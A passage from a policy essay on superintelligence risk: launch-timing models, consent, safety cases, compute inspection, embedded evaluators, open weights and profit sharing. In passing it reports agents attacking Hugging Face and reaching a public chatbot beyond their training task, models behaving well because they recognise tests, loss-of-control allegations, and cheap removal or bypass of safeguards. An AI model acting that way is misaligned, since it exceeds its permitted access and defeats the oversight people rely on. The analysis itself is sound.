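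Bostrom's argument is "person-affecting", which means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. A launch still raises life expectancy if

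*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk below about 97%. With a much smaller gain of 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting could make the launch safer, but some people would die before it happened. Bostrom gives everyone a constant yearly death rate of *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 without superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 with it. If safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate *r*, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to

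*(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)*

If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. Either way, humanity would accept nearly a one in five chance of extinction, more than half a million times the limit in Buck's story.

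Most people would refuse a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this reluctance in a later version of the model, which lengthens the best waiting time, but not dramatically.

He also thinks a late pause would achieve more than an early one, because researchers can learn only so much about AGI before they have one to study. Once they do, he expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, and fast progress for perhaps another year, before the remaining problems become harder. He would therefore move quickly towards AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

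The leading company could use its lead to take this pause, which would end when a competitor caught up. If American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. Bostrom is more worried about an open-ended ban, which might push the work into secret military programmes or become permanent. He does not think the model by itself justifies any particular policy.

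The plan depends on AGI being safe after it is built and before it is launched. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an AGI could also do serious damage before anyone decided to launch it.

The economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth against extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction in each year of use. People value a year of life at six times their annual income, and each doubling of income is equally valuable to them. They should stop using AI after the number of years, *T*, that maximises

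*e<sup>−0.01T</sup> × (6 + 0.1T)*

The first part is the chance of surviving that long, and the second is how good life would then be. The best *T* is 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and would have faced a 33% risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, so that even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, the best *T* falls to about four and a half years and the total risk to about 4%.

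Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model should tolerate much more risk if AI also makes them live longer. On the more cautious assumptions, they should accept at most a 14% risk of extinction in a single gamble for infinite wealth, but up to 57% if success also doubled everyone's remaining life. The case for accepting very high risks therefore depends much more on longer lives than on wealth.

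### Who is missing from the calculation

Bostrom's model overstates the cost of a short delay, even for people alive today. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan but implies about 207 million deaths next year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people die in old age, and using it gives a much lower launch point for short delays.

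| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch point with a 2.5% death rate | Launch point with a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Suppose the risk from launching AGI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. With Bostrom's death rate, launching immediately would be best, but with the real death rate, waiting a few years would be. So even someone who cares only about people alive today should want a delay, as long as safety work is making steady progress.

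People who also care about future generations should be willing to wait much longer, because extinction would prevent every later life, while a ten-year delay would do those generations very little harm. Bostrom leaves this view for future work, though he cites his 2003 finding that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient decides for herself, but a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including healthy people who had refused it. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

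That argument works only if the worst off receive the treatment, and Bostrom does not examine how countries would share the benefits. Someone with 40 years left who would gain only ten more should accept a risk of at most 20%, and someone who would gain nothing should accept none. The first Covid vaccines reached few people in poor countries. Treatments usually get cheaper, and a young person could wait for the price to fall, but an 80-year-old in Malawi could not. She would face the same risk of extinction as a billionaire in California but would be much less likely to get the treatment.

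The essay from Keep The Future Human argues that people can wait until AGI is safe and that almost everyone will still benefit. In the meantime, specialised AI could help researchers find new medicines. The essay acknowledges that slower cures are a real drawback, but it is too optimistic about a long wait, since more than a billion people would die within 20 years at the current rate.

### What would count as consent?

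In October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It set these conditions instead of a numerical safety threshold. One count put the signatures at 71,390.

The procedure gives people outside the companies a say, and it doesn't depend on a probability that nobody yet knows how to calculate. But it doesn't define how many scientists make a consensus or which public has to agree. If a few determined opponents could keep the ban in place forever, it would become the permanent halt that Bostrom fears, and if the companies chose the scientists, the condition would mean very little.

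The idea seems to have wide support in the United States. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of the 2,000 American adults the institute surveyed agreed with the statement, and 5% supported the status quo. The institute is a campaign group, so its poll deserves some caution, but the gap is very large.

International surveys have asked more general questions. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. When Pew asked whom people trusted to regulate AI well, the median was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China, so people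 trusted the two countries closest to building AGI less than they trusted the EU.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Seven in ten thought AI needed regulation. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced ones. That fits Bostrom's view that people with less to lose will accept more risk. But the respondents were thinking about products such as chatbots, and trusting those does not imply consent to a 10% chance of extinction.

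According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be allowed to become, but he has not said how. Requiring every person's consent would give each of them a veto. Governments can agree on behalf of their people, but many governments never face a real election.

A workable test of consent to AGI could adapt the rule that brought the Montreal Protocol into force, which required ratification by enough countries with a large enough share of consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The test might require approval from most countries, containing most of the world's people, after public hearings on evidence that the developers did not select. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something similar on a small scale for genetic engineering. Consent would also have to come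 before launch and cover a stated level of risk, because people cannot agree to a risk that nobody has described to them.

### What developers can show now

The best-known evidence consists of personal estimates. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He also said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) compares this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

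Other estimates vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%. Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports an estimate of 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has put the risk below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity.

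The answer also depends on how people combine their uncertainties. In an older contest essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6% and argues that averages mislead when the steps in a forecast are very uncertain. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the high figure, is 1.4%. Someone exposed to the risk should use 10%, because that is their overall chance of dying on the available evidence.

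Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards. These and related documents mostly rate risk by category. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That rating describes what the model might be able to do, without giving a probability that it will do it. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk of sabotage by the model very low but not negligible. For an airliner, "very low" would mean something like one in a billion, but nobody can tell what probability it means for Claude.

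The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because they happened. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training, isolated its systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that even after these changes, an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. Neither incident came close to a global catastrophe, but they show that a leading developer overestimated its controls, and did so again soon after strengthening them.

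OpenAI now wants to collect its evidence in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer might argue that its model is too weak to cause a disaster, that its controls would stop a dangerous model, or that the model has no tendency to do harm. As models improve, the first argument stops working and developers have to rely more on the other two.

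In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities keep making models harder to understand. By November it had introduced safety cases and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Delaying a flagship model costs a lot of money, so the process has a real effect on the company's decisions.

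Safety cases can still fail badly. Britain's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod aircraft before a Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the plane was safe and had missed dangers that a careful study would have found. An AI company that expects to earn billions from a model faces a similar temptation to assume the model is safe, which is a good reason for outsiders to review its case.

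On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes the company saying it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments and independent testing the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control*.

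OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing the next piece of text from eight equally likely options. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and that the proposal doesn't settle how it would be enforced or what role governments would have. More fundamentally, perplexity measures capability, and a very capable model could be safe or dangerous.

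### Why there is no trustworthy probability yet

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by testing thousands of valves. If there are no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. They therefore need about 300 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1%, and about nine million to show a rate below one in three million.

Nobody can run a full trial of whether a superintelligence would escape and kill everyone. Developers can test smaller failures many times, but the tests are not independent, because one hidden flaw in a model could affect all of them. A model might also behave well because it recognised the test. A new model may also fail in ways its predecessor could not.

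Passing a few tests proves little about how safe a system is. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time. The safer system is less than twice as likely to pass five tests in a row. Bostrom's tests are more useful for identifying terrible systems, but people outside the race would want to know much more than that a system isn't terrible.

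Bethe could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because physicists had a theory of how nuclei react. No comparable theory predicts what goals a trained AI will pursue, or what it will do once it is more capable than the people checking it. Without one, a risk estimate such as 10% or 1% is mostly somebody's judgement, and it could be far too high or far too low.

Non-racing countries could still set a limit on the risk, such as 1%, and require developers to show that they are below it. No developer can do that today, so for now the limit would work as a ban on superintelligence. These countries could also ask for conditions that somebody can check now, such as stopping a training run when the developer can no longer monitor the model reliably. Such a condition would give outsiders a definite point at which the work had to stop, though it would not show that the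 risk was below 1%.

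## What would developers have to open to outsiders?

If a developer promises a country that it will stop a training run it can no longer monitor, the country needs a way to check that the developer stopped. People who call for "openness" may mean publishing research, releasing model weights, admitting inspectors, or admitting foreign members or owners. Outsiders gain technology from published research and weights but learn little about how a developer behaves. Foreign governments most need to know about that behaviour, and they can learn about it through inspection. Apart from the EU, which can evaluate models sold in its market, hardly any government has the right to inspect a developer in another country.

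### Publishing research

Bostrom set out the main trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). In the short term, he expected openness to be mostly good for society, since more people can use and improve a method once it is public. In the longer term, wider access makes it harder for one group to monopolise AI, which Krakovna considers a reasonable fear in *Clopen AI* (2016). But Bostrom warned that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrived. The winner might then be a developer that had skipped every precaution that would have slowed its work or reduced its system's performance.

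Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and a safety method would delay it by four. It can use the method and still finish first. If it publishes enough for its rival to make up five months, its lead falls to two, and it would lose the race if it used the method.

Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and developers' goals was probably good for people alive today and future generations. But safety methods are hard to separate from other AI methods. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They meant it partly as safety research, and it later helped turn language models into commercial products such as ChatGPT.

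Countries outside the race learn from published research, which also gives them some ability to question what companies claim. A university in Nairobi can teach from a paper and build small systems, but it cannot repeat a training run that takes tens of thousands of chips. A rival company can, so publication tends to help the other racers most, much as the Bermuda Principles helped well-equipped laboratories most.

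### Releasing the weights

Open weights give a country much more, because it can run a model on its own machines, adapt it to local languages, keep its citizens' data in the country, and keep using the model if the developer's government turns hostile. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme released a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Some of that use was through DeepSeek's own free service, so the figure partly reflects price. A country without large data centres still has to rent them to run the biggest models, which leaves it dependent on their owners.

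A government that sees a dangerous new ability in a closed American model has only months to prepare before anyone can download something similar. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about three months on average. Its estimate for Chinese models, which are a different set but are mostly open, was about seven months.

Bostrom worried about leaders giving away their advantage. Today the leaders keep the weights of their best models secret, and the companies that publish theirs are mostly Chinese firms some distance behind. A Chinese release does little to help anyone overtake Anthropic, which already has better models, but it helps every developer further back. It also gives customers a cheap alternative, so a leader loses more business by holding a product back.

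Misuse is the stronger objection to open weights. Epoch's Firefox test showed that a downloadable model can already do serious harm, and safety training offers little protection. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed it from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The agency has an obvious interest in American models comparing well, but anyone can download the DeepSeek model and repeat the test.

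Developers may be able to keep dangerous knowledge out of the models they release. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model still lacked the knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it. But the model was small, and it could still use dangerous information in its prompt. The method would also be much less useful against cyberattacks, because a model that can repair software has to know how software fails.

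The best compromise for poorer countries is probably to get open-weight models after a delay, once people have used a closed version long enough to find its most dangerous abilities. But those countries still couldn't tell from the weights whether the developer had kept its promises or what it was training next.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could begin with the chips. The computing power that goes into a training run is roughly

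*number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds*

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A training run that uses 10,000 of them at 40% of capacity for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup>. If the developer refuses to reveal how efficiently it used the chips, an inspector can assume 100% and conclude that the run used at most 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

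A small error in the chip count matters less than a small error in a plutonium count. If 1,000 of those chips went missing, whoever had them would need about 900 days to repeat the run, until better methods reduced the computing power it required.

| What to check | How | How far it has come |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, building permits, power supply | Researchers already do this from public sources |
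| Number of chips | Sales records, serial numbers, physical counts | Ordinary auditing methods, but no international inspectorate has applied them to AI chips |
| Location of a chip | Timing its replies to servers in known places | Nvidia had built optional software by December 2025 |
| Size of a training run | Chip counts, power records, company logs | Companies can report it; independent checks are mostly proposals |
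| What the chips were doing | Limits on data flow, attached monitors, checks of training records | Proposals and small experiments |
| Whether the developer follows its safety rules | Evaluators on site | Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI since October 2026 |

The location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The check can show whether a chip is in Texas or Shanghai, but not which building it is in.

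Outsiders can tell from a data centre's power use how large it is, but not what it is doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article, points out that a data centre training a new model looks from the outside just like one answering questions about recipes. It would be even harder to check compliance with the speed limit that Amodei wants on AI that improves AI. He takes the SALT missile talks as a model, but satellites could count missiles, and nobody has built an instrument that measures self-improvement.

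*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would station inspectors permanently inside declared data centres and have them monitor power, heat and network traffic. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a much smaller group can answer a customer's question. The treaty would slow the connections between chips enough to prevent large training runs while still allowing ordinary use. As a precedent for constant inspection of private business, the paper cites American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without a government inspector on site.

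Reinforcement learning weakens this test. The model spends much of its training time generating answers, as it does when serving customers, so the traffic between chips can look similar in both cases.

Developers could open their training records to inspectors. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training. Inspectors would then use the developer's records to rerun a few short stretches of the training and see whether they got the same result. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried some of the necessary checks on small language models the same year. Nobody has publicly shown that these checks work on a frontier training run at a company determined to cheat.

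*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Brundage et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to catch a violation. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. If each method missed a violation half the time and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But the failures would often be related, since a government that can intimidate engineers can probably also tamper with the monitors. Brundage and colleagues say the technology still needs significant research before states could rely on it.

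In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that many of the best technical methods for verification are not yet feasible, but argue that governments can often make up for this by allowing more physical access. Governments could therefore start inspections before chip-based methods are ready, if they were willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

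### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can admit outside evaluators without a treaty. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company followed its safety rules, report incidents and examine models during training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

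At the end of the month, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
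- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator";
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that managers fix any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no testing method. Under the audit terms, the findings go to the board, and the terms don't mention the public.

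Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In October, it gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can challenge them publicly without revealing what was removed. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, has much less access and needs approval to publish.

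In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can see items such as source code, training data and unfinished models when an assessment requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.

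This is useful work, but it is narrower than Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation, which could deter someone who wanted to report a cover-up. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge.

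The companies choose their evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators can publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

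Financial ties between evaluators and developers are another problem. Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has also proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one (The Decoder). In November, Amodei called for a law requiring embedded evaluators. If that law included the assignment system, it would fix much of the problem inside the United States.

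Foreign governments still see only what the evaluators publish, unless a company agrees to show them more. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and can ask a court to order the company to hand over internal records. Kenya has no comparable power. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and Beijing has little reason to trust an auditor selected by an American company, just as Washington would have little reason to trust one selected by Alibaba.

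### Admitting foreign members or owners

A country that joins an AGI project learns more than it would from a report, and may get a vote. Foreign shareholders can also get votes and profits, though a small shareholder sees little beyond the published accounts. But a member country could learn enough to build its own system, or one of its people could pass the project's secrets to somebody else.

British scientists joined the Manhattan Project in 1943, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Congress ended most of the cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain used what its scientists had learned to test its own bomb in 1952. A country that joined an AGI project would therefore want the host to protect its membership by law. The host would be wise to give members a say in when to train and release a model without giving most of them access to its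 weights or code.

### The security objection

Inspectors can also leak secrets, and some may be spies. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, which helped confirm Iraq's longstanding claim that the inspectors were spying. AI companies fear that evaluators will take valuable methods to a competitor. The companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

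The usual answer is managed access, in which inspectors see enough to answer an agreed question while the host protects everything else. American and Russian inspectors, for example, could count warheads that were kept under covers. An AI inspector could question a model on the developer's own machines, read training logs in a room with no way to copy them, and leave with only a finding. In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute to try a technical version that hid the model's weights from the tester and the test questions from the model's owner. They used a small stand-in model, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the method would protect a valuable one.

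Managed access works less well when inspectors need to see the very thing the developer wants to keep secret. Suppose a new training method makes a model much more capable but also makes its reasoning impossible to follow. An inspector cannot judge the danger without understanding the method, but the developer would lose its advantage if a rival understood it too. The two sides could let a few inspectors from neutral countries examine the method and report only whether the developer had met the conditions placed on it. If the developer refused even that, the inspectors should be free to say so, and other governments could treat the refusal as a failed inspection.

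### The least an outside government would need to see

To know that a developer was keeping its promises, an outside government would need at least:

- the location of every large cluster of AI chips, the approximate number of chips, and who controls them;
- notice before any training run above an agreed size, and a record of the computing power it used;
- the conditions under which the developer has promised to stop, with a finding on whether it met them;
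- prompt reports of serious incidents;
- a list of what the inspectors asked to see and could not.

Developers would have to let inspectors they did not choose visit at short notice and interview staff in private. Few countries could afford their own team of inspectors, so most would have to rely on a shared inspectorate, as they rely on the IAEA to inspect nuclear material.

Nobody could build AGI from this information, because it includes no weights, source code, architecture or training data. A rival who learned that a run took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would still not know how to use them. The locations would help an enemy target data centres, but most of the largest can already be found in satellite images.

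Governments would have to declare their own projects too, and inspectors would have to look for any they hid. An undeclared cluster of 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because it would draw about 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is as much as a small city uses. A cluster of 1,000 would need only 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary factory. As training methods improve, the smaller cluster will be able to do more, and inspectors will depend increasingly on chip sales records and employees willing to talk to find it.

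## What share of the gains, and of the decisions, would other countries need?

Even if inspectors confirmed that a developer was building AGI safely, AGI could still leave Kenya poorer and less independent than it is now. Countries outside the race have asked for money, access to the technology and a part in decisions about it. A country that got only money could become richer but lose control of its own affairs.

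### Why the racers might share

In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but they kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, use the story to argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their reasons is that inventors rely on knowledge that many people built together. *Democratising AI* (2023) makes a similar point about AI models, whose training data took centuries of human effort to produce.

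Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also appeal to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which in 1948 gave everyone a right to share in the benefits of science. They admit that this argument is weaker once people's basic needs are met, and that it doesn't settle whether companies or governments have the duty to share those benefits. The argument therefore supports a guaranteed minimum better than it supports equal shares.

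Bostrom and colleagues rely less on rights than on compensation for risk, insurance against losing, and the low cost of generosity in a very rich world. They also explain why people can't easily buy this insurance themselves. AI may move income from wages to capital, which fewer people own. Stakes in private companies and national economies are often not for sale, and investors may miss most of the gain before they notice which assets are rising.

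The racers also need other countries' help. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that the United States had to coordinate its chip controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that a share of AI resources could persuade countries far from the frontier to join a safety treaty. But this kind of bargain favours countries in the chip trade, and the claim of a country like Malawi depends much more on the argument about compensation.

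### Why they might refuse

In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. A government that sent AI profits abroad would also have to justify this to workers who had lost their jobs to AI. They would have a fair objection, since they deserve compensation too, and a proposal that ignored them would probably not survive an election.

Investors would object too, because they finance AI in the hope of keeping the profits. Taking a tenth of every dollar would discourage some of them from investing. A levy on only the largest profits would discourage fewer, though some investors are betting on those profits. Dennis and colleagues add that moving scarce chips and engineers away from the leading developers could delay discoveries that would have helped poorer countries. The delay would matter less if those developers are already moving too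 fast to be safe.

The most optimistic objection is that markets will spread the benefits anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2, and the price of using a given model has fallen quickly. But in early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through Anthropic's paid service for developers cost about $18 a month, or 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices will probably keep falling, but lower prices would do little for someone who had lost her income to AI.

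### What a percentage would be worth

The world economy produced about $117 trillion in 2025. Suppose AI companies made profits equal to 1% of that and shared a tenth of them equally among 8.3 billion people. Each person would get

*0.1 × 0.01 × $117 trillion / 8.3 billion = about $14 a year*

That is less than five days' income at the international poverty line of $3 a day. If profits reached 20% of world output, the payment would be $282, or about $2,800 if AI also made the world economy ten times larger.

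Even $282 might not replace what a country lost. The Philippines' outsourcing industry, which includes many call centres, earned about $38 billion in 2024, or roughly $330 per Filipino. A country that lost such an industry could receive its full share of the profits and still be worse off, although cheaper goods and services would make up some of the difference.

Sharing equally is also an expensive way to guarantee a minimum. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. Paying the full $3 to all 830 million of them would cost $909 billion a year, or 0.8% of world output. A tenth of profits would easily cover this if profits were 20% of world output, but would come to only $141 a year for each person if profits were 1%.

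### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The promise works like an income tax whose brackets grow with the world economy. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, then 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

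In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

The table applies the same brackets to the economy of 2025. It assumes that everyone in the world gets an equal payment.

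| Profits, as a share of world output | A flat tenth | Windfall Clause, one company | Windfall Clause, four equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $14 | $1.27 | $0.85 |
| 5% | $70 | $114 | $33 |
| 20% | $282 | $960 | $456 |

Four companies would pay less than one company with the same total profits, because more of their profits would fall into the lower brackets. At the two higher profit levels, they would pay less than half as much. A company could therefore pay much less by splitting itself up, unless the contract counted related companies as one. Competition between separate companies would also reduce the payments, but it would make it less likely that one of them dominated everyone else.

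At present the clause would raise almost nothing. A company would owe nothing on its first $117 billion or so of profit, and Anthropic's annualised revenue is only $81 billion, so it would pay nothing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. It would have owed 1% of the last $15 billion, or $150 million, about two cents for each person in the world.

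### Would companies sign, and would a court make them pay?

O'Keefe and colleagues thought the promise would be cheap to make. They put its expected cost at about $650 million in present value for a company with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion profits in their example. Gilead Sciences, a drug company and the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year in the same dollars. In return, an AI company would show that it was serious about benefiting humanity, and might face less political hostility if AI destroyed many jobs.

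Their main legal argument also rests on the low expected cost. American directors must act in the company's interest, but courts give them wide freedom to make donations and judge their decisions by what was known at the time. In 2005, a year in which Facebook had been valued at only $100 million, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that later brought him more than $5 billion before tax. It would have been absurd to offer him that much in cash at the start.

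That argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now. If the chance of such profits were 20%, the same promise would cost about $13 billion, and directors would find it harder to defend. Investors who value Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion think very large profits are possible. But Anthropic and OpenAI are now both public benefit corporations, so their directors could also defend the promise by weighing a public purpose against shareholders' returns.

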